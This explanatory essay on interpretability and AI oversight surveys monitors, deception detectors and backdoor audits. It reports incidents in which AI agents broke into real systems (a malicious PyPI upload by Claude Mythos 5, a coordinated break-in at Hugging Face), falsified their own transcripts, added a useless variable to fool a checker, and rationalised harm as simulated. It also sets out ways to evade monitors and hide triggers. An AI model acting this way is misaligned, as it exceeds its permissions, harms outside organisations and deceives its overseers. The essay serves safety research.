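Combining the two kinds of monitor can reduce errors because they may fail on different requests. Suppose a probe and a text classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 10% do. The number of misses they share therefore matters more than either monitor's own score. Flagging a request whenever either monitor does would also produce close to the sum of their false alarms.

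Monitors affect decisions most directly, because each alarm can lead a system to block an answer or stop an agent. But a probe works without any explanation of the network, so its success does little to support the case for complete reverse engineering. Probes can also fail against a determined opponent. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers stopped a probe from catching any of its target cases. They needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

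Anthropic also runs the newer monitors that Lindsey does not yet trust as the main defence. Developers could measure how much these add by replaying past incidents and counting those that only the newer monitors catch.

### Investigating attacks on real systems

During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to break into a fictional company, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

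Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic relied on such statements when it first described the incidents, on 30 July, as closer to operational failures. In a later assessment, it withdrew that judgment and concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless. Its researchers had used several methods to test whether the model believed what it wrote.

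| What the researchers did | Result | Used internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Showed each piece of evidence to fresh copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of it a sign of a real system, against about 1% during the incident | No |
| Added clearer signs that the systems were real, just before the model committed to the upload | The model wrote that they might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but acted outside its test environment about as often as before | No |
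| Reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch | It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier | No |
| Measured how strongly activations resembled those that usually precede words such as "perhaps" | Signs of doubt at 11.6% of positions where the model called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in a control | Yes |
| Had an NLA describe activations when the model called the environment simulated | In 44 of 234 actions (19%), the description indicated that it was real | Yes |
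| Had an NLA describe activations when the model told researchers its actions were harmless | Consistent signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | Yes |

Anthropic considers the results from the model's internals inconclusive on their own. They weakly suggest that the model had doubts it did not express. Even the signs of rationalisation could appear simply because the model was writing an argument for continuing, which would produce activations related to making that argument.

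The same problem affects the findings on another model, which Anthropic uses only for research and which also broke into outside systems. When researchers asked whether it would go on if it knew that its target was real, it usually said it would not, then went on anyway. The NLA's output showed consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and none when the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. This contrast may not mean much, because the model stopped after only 15 of the answers in which it ruled out attacking real targets. If those 15 were the comparison, there would be a 48% chance of finding no signs in them even if rationalisation were equally common in both groups.

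The black-box experiments alone would therefore have supported Anthropic's revised judgment almost as strongly. Anthropic's researchers say they trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions most, because they have more experience interpreting them. The company also made several practical changes before it finished the investigation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes changes including more thorough monitoring and better isolation of the environments in which models train and take tests. Since then, Anthropic has added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, to see whether a model will go out of bounds.

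The best argument for using internals is an incident involving Mythos 5 that a monitor missed. Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, using the models' written reasoning, and they caught the other incidents. In the Mythos 5 case, the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated and judged that there was no real harm. An NLA might have raised an alarm, since its descriptions contradicted that argument 44 times. To use an NLA as a monitor, Anthropic would also need to know how often it describes a genuine simulation as real.

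Other safeguards would have worked without anyone having to determine what the model believed. The models ran without the protections that Anthropic includes in its products. One of these, the cyber classifiers in Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident from its own tests, in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 more aggressive than the other models they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

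Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case raises the same question. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Steering against test awareness, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, could help settle the dispute. If the newer models' rates stayed low with that awareness suppressed, improved training would be the more likely explanation.

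### Removing a concept during training

Researchers can also use a model's internals to change what it learns. The project on misleading cues that Google DeepMind's team supervised produced a method called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. The researchers first identify directions in the activations that represent concepts they don't want the model to use. During each step of fine-tuning, they remove those directions by replacing the activations *h* with

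*h* − (*h · v* / *v · v*) *v*

where *v* is the unwanted direction. In the toy model, *h* is (2, 5, 3) and *v* is (2, 0, 1), so *h · v* is 7 and *v · v* is 5. The calculation subtracts 1.4 times the direction and leaves (−0.8, 5, 1.6), which scores exactly 0 for the concept. Ordinary steering subtracts the same amount from every text, whereas this removes however much of the concept each text contains. The concept can't help the model reduce its training error, so training has no reason to strengthen the model's reliance on it. Developers can then run the finished model without the subtraction.

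One test of concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. CAFT reduced the misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task. The experiments used open models, so no release depended on the result.

CAFT has two likely weak points. Somebody has to recognise the unwanted concept before training, and the network may represent that concept in more than one direction. If so, the model could still learn from the others after one is removed.

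The black-box alternative is to change the training data, for instance by adding examples in which the misleading cue points to the wrong answer. This is simpler where developers can do it. CAFT is useful when they can't, or don't know what examples to add. The comparable improvement in Anthropic's released models came from changes in training. Anthropic found that adding more training exercises aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a new test, and thinks this may partly explain why its latest models do better, though it did not find a single cause of the bias.

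### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate: two from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working with METR. They spent six days at OpenAI.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. Agents looking for ways to cheat discovered they could leave each other messages in a system meant for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic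 scorer worked.

The investigators' main evidence was those messages and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. METR does not list activations among its main sources. Henry searched the 91-page report and found no use of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic", and reported the same for OpenAI's 51-page account. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the outside investigators relied on transcripts. OpenAI may still have examined the model's internals and left that work out of its public account.

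The investigators had little opportunity to do so themselves. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Henry quotes METR as saying that the investigators could not query this model and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

The investigators could reconstruct from the transcripts alone the order of events, how the agents divided the work, and the reasons the agents gave for joining an attack they recognised was outside their task. But the agents had also researched how to falsify their own records, because they believed the scorer would read them. They made some transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. The investigators found such changes, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

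Access to the model's weights could have helped with those transcripts. A network computes essentially the same activations each time it processes the same text, so investigators can replay a transcript and examine the activations. If an agent falsified only the record of a command, its activations while it wrote the command might still have represented what it was really doing. If it had also altered its written reasoning, the replay would have produced the activations for the altered text. Developers could avoid this by running probes while the agents work and storing the scores where the agents can't reach them.

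According to OpenAI, preventing the attack didn't require any of this. In a passage Henry quotes, the company says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running during the exercises. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating and about the message board, so a monitor reading their reasoning could have detected both. Mythos 5 instead wrote an excuse, which the equivalent monitor at Anthropic accepted. Examining the model's internals could therefore add more in the Mythos 5 case than in OpenAI's.

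OpenAI has since given outsiders some access to its models' internals. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse models' internals, mainly for monitoring training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will use evidence from training, safety tests and internal use to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. If both groups examine the same models, OpenAI could compare their findings to see which problems only Goodfire's methods detected.

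## Can looking inside a model show that it is not deceiving us?

OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating, so investigators could read what they were doing. A model skilled at deceiving its developers would not write about its deception, and it would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Its results would match an honest model's, so good results alone could not show that it was honest. Faking its activations should be harder, because the model has to work out its real plan somewhere in them. This reasoning underlies the strongest promise made for interpretability, that researchers could look inside a model and establish that it is honest.

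Nanda once believed this promise, but in May 2025 he argued against it. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes his central claim: interpretability may demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." He also thought no current line of research, whether or not it looks inside the model, would produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems, meaning roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thought supporters of interpretability saw the flaws of black-box tests but overlooked equally deep flaws in their own methods.

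### How researchers could miss a deceptive model

Researchers can't recognise deception in a feature their tools never extracted. Nanda guesses that an ability as important as deception is in the readable part of a network, not in its long tail of messy rules, but he can't be sure. He also doesn't know whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%.

The features that researchers extract are approximations. Someone who understood 99.9% of a model might propose running only that part, to exclude anything hidden in the rest. Nanda doubts that SAEs would allow this, because the activations they reconstruct can carry information that the feature labels don't capture. Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature labelled "politeness" has a strength of 2.0 in tests and 2.1 in real use. The label is correct both times, but the difference could trigger misbehaviour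 in later layers, and would then do so in the supposedly safe copy too.

Researchers also have no known answer against which to check an explanation of what a model intends. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked for directions to the tower, the model described how to get to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that they had only drowned it out. If somebody mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome". Both explanations fitted the first results, and researchers could tell them apart only because they already knew where Obama was born.

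Finally, a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that particular tools can't read them. Nanda is not very confident in this forecast as a whole, because he doesn't feel able to predict what thousands of AI researchers working on interpretability might achieve.

### What a finding and a clean result are worth

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are deceptive, and a test of the models' internals catches 60% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Nobody knows the real numbers. The test flags 60 deceptive models and 45 honest ones, so a flagged model has a 57% chance (60 in 105) of being deceptive, up from 10% before the test. It passes 40 deceptive models and 855 honest ones, so a model that passes still has a 4.5% chance (40 in 895) of being deceptive.

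In symbols, if *p* is the probability of deception before the test, *d* the share of deceptive models it catches and *f* the share of honest models it wrongly flags, the probability after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

| Share of deceptive models the test catches | Probability of deception after a finding | Probability of deception after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
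| 20% | 31% | 8.6% |
| 60% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 69% | 0.1% |

A clean result from the test that catches 60% of deceptive models more than halves the risk. That is useful to a company choosing between two similar models, but not enough for one that wants to give a model control of something irreplaceable. To bring the risk down to one in a thousand, the test would have to catch about 99% of deceptive models, and developers would need evidence that it does. If it caught all of 300 models known to be deceptive, they could be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of similar ones, but nobody has that many to test. For developers who think the test is equally likely to catch 60% or 20% of deceptive models, the risk after a clean result is 6.6%.

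In the table, the probability that a model is deceptive after a finding never rises above 69%, because 45 honest models fail the test however many deceptive ones it catches. But investigators can raise it by checking what the test found, such as a particular feature or a suspicious answer. If they clear 40 of the 45 honest models without clearing any deceptive ones, the probability rises to 92%. A clean result gives them nothing to follow up. This difference is the best reason to accept Nanda's claim that interpretability is better at exposing deception than at ruling it out.

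### Several imperfect layers

Nanda told Wiblin that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful", provided that nobody relies on it alone. He recommends stacking safeguards like slices of Swiss cheese, so that the holes in one slice are covered by another. Probes could be a cheap first layer. Some black-box layers are more inventive than simply watching the model's behaviour:

- Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have already concluded that it isn't in a test.
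- They can put the same question to many copies that can't coordinate, and look for inconsistent answers.
- They can build honeypots, which are situations that tempt a model to reveal its aims.

Suppose a developer uses three layers, each as good as the 60% test, and their failures are independent. About 6 of the 100 deceptive models and 772 of the 900 honest ones pass all three, so a model that passes all three has about a 0.8% chance of being deceptive. At least one layer wrongly flags each of the other 128 or so honest models.

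Assuming that the layers fail independently is optimistic when the model being tested is trying to pass. Suppose 20 of the 100 deceptive models can fool every layer, while each layer still catches 60 of the 100. About 21 deceptive models then pass all three layers, and the chance that a model that passes is deceptive is 2.7%. Adding a fourth layer that the same 20 models can fool would not catch any of them. Nanda defends interpretability on the ground that it may catch some of what black-box methods miss, even if it is no more accurate than they are.

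He expects these layers to be most useful against powerful systems that are not yet superintelligent. A much more capable system could study all of the layers and plan around them.

### Nobody has a reliable set of examples

To measure how many deceptive models a test catches, researchers need models or answers that they know to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field doesn't have them. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome.

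A stick insect misleads predators with its body. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened, whereas a poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. An observer can begin to distinguish these two cases by changing what the audience believes. If the dog keeps whining at an openly sceptical owner, it has probably learned a habit.

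In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and penalised it when a monitor caught it mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically, which the monitor did not detect. The model might have been concealing its reasons, or it might have acquired a reflex for harsher wording.

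Role-play makes labelling even harder. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count this answer as dishonest. When asked who had probably written prompts like these, Gemini very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

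A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise, whereas a simple request to stop role-playing almost always ended the role-play in MASK. If Gemini believed that it was Qwen, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would be training the detector on a mislabelled example.

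Published deception detectors have limitations that matter for auditing. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a common kind of deception probe, trained on contrasting instructions, often flags harmless fiction and role-play. In *Rift* (2026), researchers told a model that it could win a bluffing game by making the user believe something false, and let it invent the lie. Every invented lie had a higher "residual rank", roughly the number of independent directions that the activations occupy, than the truthful answer about the same fact. The comparison identified every lie, but the model lied because the game required it to, and an auditor seldom has a truthful version of a suspicious answer for comparison. The rank rose further when the researchers also asked the model to hide its lie, though they warn that the longer prompt might have caused this.

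Smith and colleagues considered five ways around the labelling problem and concluded that each is useful but insufficient.

| Way around the problem | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intent | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and decide whether fiction counts |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A detector might learn to find only the deception that models write down |
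| Train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it | Researchers must check that it holds the belief, which is harder if it hides the belief well |
| Study misbehaviour in realistic use | Each case has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there |
| Train on simple deception and hope that the detector generalises | It may work, but nobody can confirm it without strategic examples |

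The first, lie detection, has the most support. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a lie detector as a method that classifies whether a statement is a lie for the model being tested. It argues that developers can't trust safety tests without lie detection, and that solving the problem would reduce many risks at once. But a detector that only catches statements the model knows are false would miss a model that misleads people with true ones.

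Anthropic's exercise with the planted objective had a known correct answer because researchers had trained that objective into the model. But a goal that a model acquired by itself might look different inside the network.

### What a detector would look for

Even with good examples, there might be no single thing for a detector to find. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) distinguishes two ways of describing a model. An intentional description refers to beliefs and aims, as in "it wants the user to think that the code is safe". An algorithmic description sets out the steps of the model's computation. Interpretability produces algorithmic descriptions, but a developer worried about deception needs an intentional one.

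Sometimes a single feature inside a model matches a mental state or behaviour, as when one direction in the activations governs whether the model refuses a request. Angelou and Smith think that many research plans assume such a match for every mental state. Their counterexample is a chess program that searches through possible moves. It knows that one move is better than another, but this knowledge comes from the whole search and is not stored in any single part of the program. They also borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who sees Oxford's colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. Someone could similarly label every part of a network and still ask where the deception is.

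They suggest breaking strategic deception into the abilities it requires. A deceiver has to predict what people will believe, know something about its own situation, pursue a goal over time, and reason without revealing it. Ordinary models already have some of these abilities, so researchers can collect many examples and look for each ability separately. But honest models use most of the same abilities, for example when they teach, so detectors built this way would flag many capable models that are honest. The detectors could still show that a model is able to deceive, which is useful for deciding how closely to watch it.

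Judging whether a model is deceiving us raises the philosophical question of what it means for a model to believe something. Thormann (2026) describes a family of views on which a system has a belief if attributing that belief best explains what observers see. Some versions count only behaviour as evidence, while the philosopher David Chalmers's version also counts internal computation. Smith and colleagues take a practical view close to the behaviour-only versions, on which a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps people predict its behaviour. On their view, looking inside a model is valuable because it could help predict what the model will do in untested situations.

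### Behaviour that no search could find

Some critics think that the mathematics of computation limits detection, even in principle. A website typically stores a scrambled version of a user's password, called a hash, and compares it with the scrambled version of whatever the user types. Scrambling is quick, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Someone could build a network that used the same method to check its input for a secret phrase, and that behaved well until the phrase appeared. An investigator with every weight could read the hash and still not know the phrase. If the phrase contains 128 random bits, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

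The blogger Dmitry accepts this argument in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie's essay, and goes further. Dmitry thinks that it is probably mathematically impossible to tell deceptive behaviour from harmless randomness in the weights of every possible network, and that a network the size of GPT-3 could hide its deception from any AI small enough to fit in the universe.

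But developers get networks by training, which makes small adjustments that each reduce the error a little, not by picking at random from all possible networks. A nearly correct password fails a password check just as any other wrong one does, so small adjustments are unlikely to produce such a check. Dmitry compares this to ordinary software. Nobody can prove how an arbitrary program will behave, yet programmers do prove important facts about particular programs that people use. The practical question is then whether good detection methods will arrive before dangerous systems do, and whether they will be cheap enough.

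Dmitry also sketches how detection might succeed without a complete explanation of the network. An engineer can check that a bridge is stable without tracking the vibrations of its crystals, because the small-scale details affect the whole only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. If networks are similar, only a handful of large-scale behaviours would be active at any moment, and a monitor could check whether deception was among them at every token with little compute. The chess program is a reason to think this may not hold. Dmitry claims only that the account is plausible enough to rebut the view that the whole field is unworkable, not that it is more likely than not.

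The reply is strong for hidden behaviour that arises by accident, but weaker when somebody hides the behaviour on purpose, because they can choose a construction that training would never find. An intruder with access to the weights could do this. AI agents that help to build their successors could also do it in principle, and they already write most of the code at the leading companies.

A few researchers are working on the mathematical problem directly. According to Henry, Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center is looking for algorithms that analyse a network's weights to predict its behaviour. Christiano gives this a 5% to 10% chance of producing a major breakthrough, but still thinks it is probably the most promising option for the effort involved.

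### When written reasoning reveals less

Until recently, developers could look for deception more easily by reading a model's chain of thought, though it was never a perfect record of the model's reasoning. Nanda told Wiblin about a study in which researchers asked models which of two elements had the larger atomic number, then asked again with the order swapped. The models sometimes gave inconsistent answers, supported each with conveniently chosen facts, and never mentioned the order. Nanda thinks the study sets the wrong standard, and that developers should ask whether a model could do something seriously harmful without writing about it. For hard tasks, it seemed that models could not, because they needed the written steps to do the work.

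Evidence from 2026 weakens that reassurance. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had become better at solving problems silently. This doesn't show that the model hides anything, but a model could also plan silently around any problem it can solve silently.

Akulakov, a newsletter writer, recounts an episode from the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. The model used macros in a task where it was apparently not supposed to, then added a variable called "No_macro_used" to its script and set it to true. The variable did nothing except make the script look compliant to an automatic checker. The model's written reasoning didn't mention any of this, but Anthropic's tool for translating activations into text produced a description of a trick to hide intent from such checks. These translations can be wrong, but the useless variable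 is separate evidence for the same conclusion. A careful reader could have found the variable in the script, and the translation helped explain why it was there. The system card also covers awareness of tests and graders that the model didn't put in writing.

OpenAI called the drop in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its own chain of thought, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes monitoring harder, because a model that can choose what its reasoning looks like can also leave things out, though Forkast describes the higher score as an improvement. Forkast links the less readable reasoning to a technique called recurrent depth.

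OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. However, OpenAI warns in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Nanda's point about clean results also applies to behavioural tests.

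When a model's reasoning is less readable, its internals become more valuable, since they may be the only remaining record of a plan it didn't state. But detectors that use internals also become harder to check. Smith and colleagues accept written reasoning as a sound source of labels for current models, because the clearest known cases of deception are those in which a model stated its intent. As models write less down, researchers will have fewer such cases from the newest models, where they need them most.

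Researchers could prepare by collecting clear cases now from models that still write out their intentions. They could train detectors on the activations from those cases, then test them on models that have followed an instruction to keep their written reasoning clean, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests. The labels would be partly reliable, since the researchers gave the instruction and know what the model was hiding. But a detector that passed this test might still miss a model that hides its reasoning for its own purposes rather than on request.

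## Could interpretability research do harm?

An unreliable detector can do harm if it makes developers less careful, or if they train a model until the detector stops finding anything. It does little damage if everyone knows its limits. Some critics also argue that interpretability research improves AI's capabilities faster than its safety.

### Faster AI progress

Segerie also suggested in a 2023 essay that interpretability research could be harmful overall. Someone who knows why a network works has a better chance of improving it. Segerie thought developers would find it easier to use such insights to raise performance than to improve oversight, because they can measure performance but have no clear measure of safety. One example was the logit lens, a method for reading a model's provisional next word from its middle layers. Segerie wrote that people had used the idea to make models run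 faster but not to build a monitor for deception. The example is weak because the researchers who made models faster used a similar method but did not cite the logit lens.

The same year, AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways interpretability could speed up AI progress in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* A finding might improve models directly, it might inspire someone else's improvement, or interpretability tools might help developers try changes and see their effects more quickly. They found no case of a finding improving models directly, but two papers on new network designs credited Anthropic's work on induction heads.

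One of those designs, H3, dates from December 2022. In a standard language model, every token attends to the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. H3 replaces most of this with a calculation that grows only slightly faster than the text. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that calculation is about 6,000 times smaller, ignoring constant factors that narrow the gap in practice. Chan later wrote that he knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had contributed to a leading model. He thought this was because most attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping as the networks grow.

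Christopher Potts describes more such cases in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* and considers them successes. He argues that long study of attention led to many fundamental improvements. For instance, researchers noticed that some tokens attract attention regardless of their meaning. Potts concedes that much of this work was informal analysis mixed with intuition, unlike the structured methods that dominate the field. If this work counts as interpretability research, the field has sped up AI progress more than Chan's account suggests.

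A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that safety and capability are "all one tech tree", just as physicists could not have learned to build a nuclear reactor without learning much of what goes into a bomb. On this view, people can align a network only as well as they understand it, and the same understanding lets them improve it, so tools too weak to speed up AI progress would also be too weak to help with safety.

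Even so, the same insight can help safety researchers more than capability researchers. Suppose capability researchers have ten ideas for solving a problem, each with an independent 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 97%, and an eleventh idea raises it only to 98%. If safety researchers have one such idea, a second raises their chance from 30% to 51%. This reply fails when improvements add up instead of replacing one another. For example, a method that cuts the cost of training by 10% is still useful after ten others have done the same.

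### Models that edit other models

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that made the concern more concrete. They asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, by changing its weights directly instead of training it. ITHome's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, describes how it worked. In 85 of 96 initial test answers, Qwen repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra could use Python and a limited number of trial runs. It found two layers that wrote a direction associated with repetition into the activations, and weakened that direction by changing 131,072 of the model's 800 million weights. Qwen's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

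This is interpretability in the full sense, because Astra located a mechanism, used it to explain a failure, and intervened. But the edit removed an obstacle without teaching the model any new mathematics. When the MIT researchers repeated the exercise on a Gemma model that rarely got stuck, its score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

Other groups found further limits within weeks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) spent three days at the Alan Turing Institute repeating the MIT experiments in which Astra wrote small networks from scratch. Astra's networks for the video game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, close to the original 517. A conventionally trained network scored 25 in the MIT comparison, but that was probably a weak baseline. Another group had reached 679 with a better-tuned version of the same training method, though perhaps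 under different scoring. On handwritten digits, which nobody can recognise with a few simple rules, Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and ordinary training gave 97%.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested language models on 42 tasks of this kind and found that the agents could read small networks but not yet patch language models. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that completed edits performed about as well as ordinary further training, and concludes that the method adds "legibility, not accuracy". That would be good for safety, since developers could read the changes without losing performance.

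Some observers worried that a model might improve its own weights, become better at improving them, and repeat the cycle. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which Fan and colleagues had a model with 27 billion weights rewrite itself without the usual training calculations. Goworek and colleagues doubt that the approach will drive such a cycle soon, because running a leading model to write weights may cost more than training a small network.

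Where Astra's skill came from may matter more than how large it is now. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people. Consistent with this, Goworek and colleagues report that while analysing some very small language models, Astra used a method that Elhage and colleagues had published, although the MIT researchers had never mentioned it. If Barez is right, published interpretability research has already helped to give a commercial model a new ability, which none of Hobbhahn and Chan's three routes covers.

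Nobody has measured how much interpretability has contributed to AI progress overall, but the contributions that can be traced look small compared with other causes. Hobbhahn and Chan attributed most past advances to broad insights combined with trial and error. AI agents that write code and run experiments are now a much larger influence. According to thezvi, Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". However, a few findings account for most of any field's effect, so interpretability could still have a large effect later, most likely if researchers come to understand networks completely.

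### Convincing explanations that are wrong

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could audit a model by reading its weights as plain text, without running any code. They trained small language models to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared, then asked Astra which of two models they had poisoned. When they mixed the poison in throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all ten runs, but it mistook a handful of rarely used tokens for the trigger. These were probably traces of the gibberish. A developer who acted on Astra's explanation would have blocked the wrong tokens and left the real keyword working.

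When the researchers had added the poison at the end of training, Astra chose correctly in seven of ten runs. Random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. Astra mostly concluded that the model had learned to stop writing early, which was also wrong.

A weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave confident answers when there was nothing to explain. The researchers scrambled the weights of eight networks that had learned to play video games, which destroyed the information about which game each one played. DeepSeek still answered "Pac-Man" for seven of them, with a median confidence of 80%. Such errors will matter more as agents take over labelling neurons and writing explanations.

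Even a successful intervention can be misleading. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an agent may find a helpful edit by trying many, without understanding the network. The agent could then give a plausible explanation for the edit that worked, and the higher score would seem to confirm it.

People make such mistakes too, and the field has no agreed way to catch them. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed. A safety team that had read only one of the papers would have had no reason to doubt it.

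False confidence can make a company less safe even when its interpretability tool works. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 of every 100 dangerous models, and the company adds an interpretability test that catches 30 of every 100, independently of the behavioural tests. If the behavioural testers work as hard as before, 14 dangerous models get past both tests instead of 20. If they become less careful because they trust the new test, and catch only 65, about 25 get past. Adding the new test lets more dangerous models through if the behavioural tests then catch fewer than about 71.

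Segerie also suspected that some safety research at large companies serves to make their other work look legitimate. The companies' published statements about interpretability offer little support for this so far. Anthropic called the evidence from Mythos 5's internals inconclusive, and Lindsey does not trust the newer monitors as a main defence. But companies can add caveats late. OpenAI published its safety document for Astra on 3 September 2026 and expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests six days later, asking readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures and the gaps in monitoring. Those tests were not specifically about interpretability, but anyone who read only the original version would have missed the fuller warning.

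### Using a detector to train the model

Developers can also use an interpretability tool to correct a model. In the simplest version, they reward the model for

*r* − λ*s*

where *r* is the score for doing its task, *s* is the detector's reading of, say, deception, and λ sets how heavily that reading counts. Training lowers *s*, and there are two ways for this to happen. The model may stop deceiving people, or it may go on deceiving them while the detector no longer registers it. The formula rewards both equally. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to end in disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

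The question became practical in 2025 and 2026, when researchers began to use model internals in training more often. Opponents want developers to keep interpretability tools out of training, so that there is at least one test the model has had no chance to adapt to. Supporters reply that developers already train models on human ratings, which a model can also learn to score well on without being honest, and that a signal from inside the model might be harder to fake. Nanda had argued in 2023 that researchers needed to practise training on internals and find out whether it fixes a model or only makes its failures subtler.

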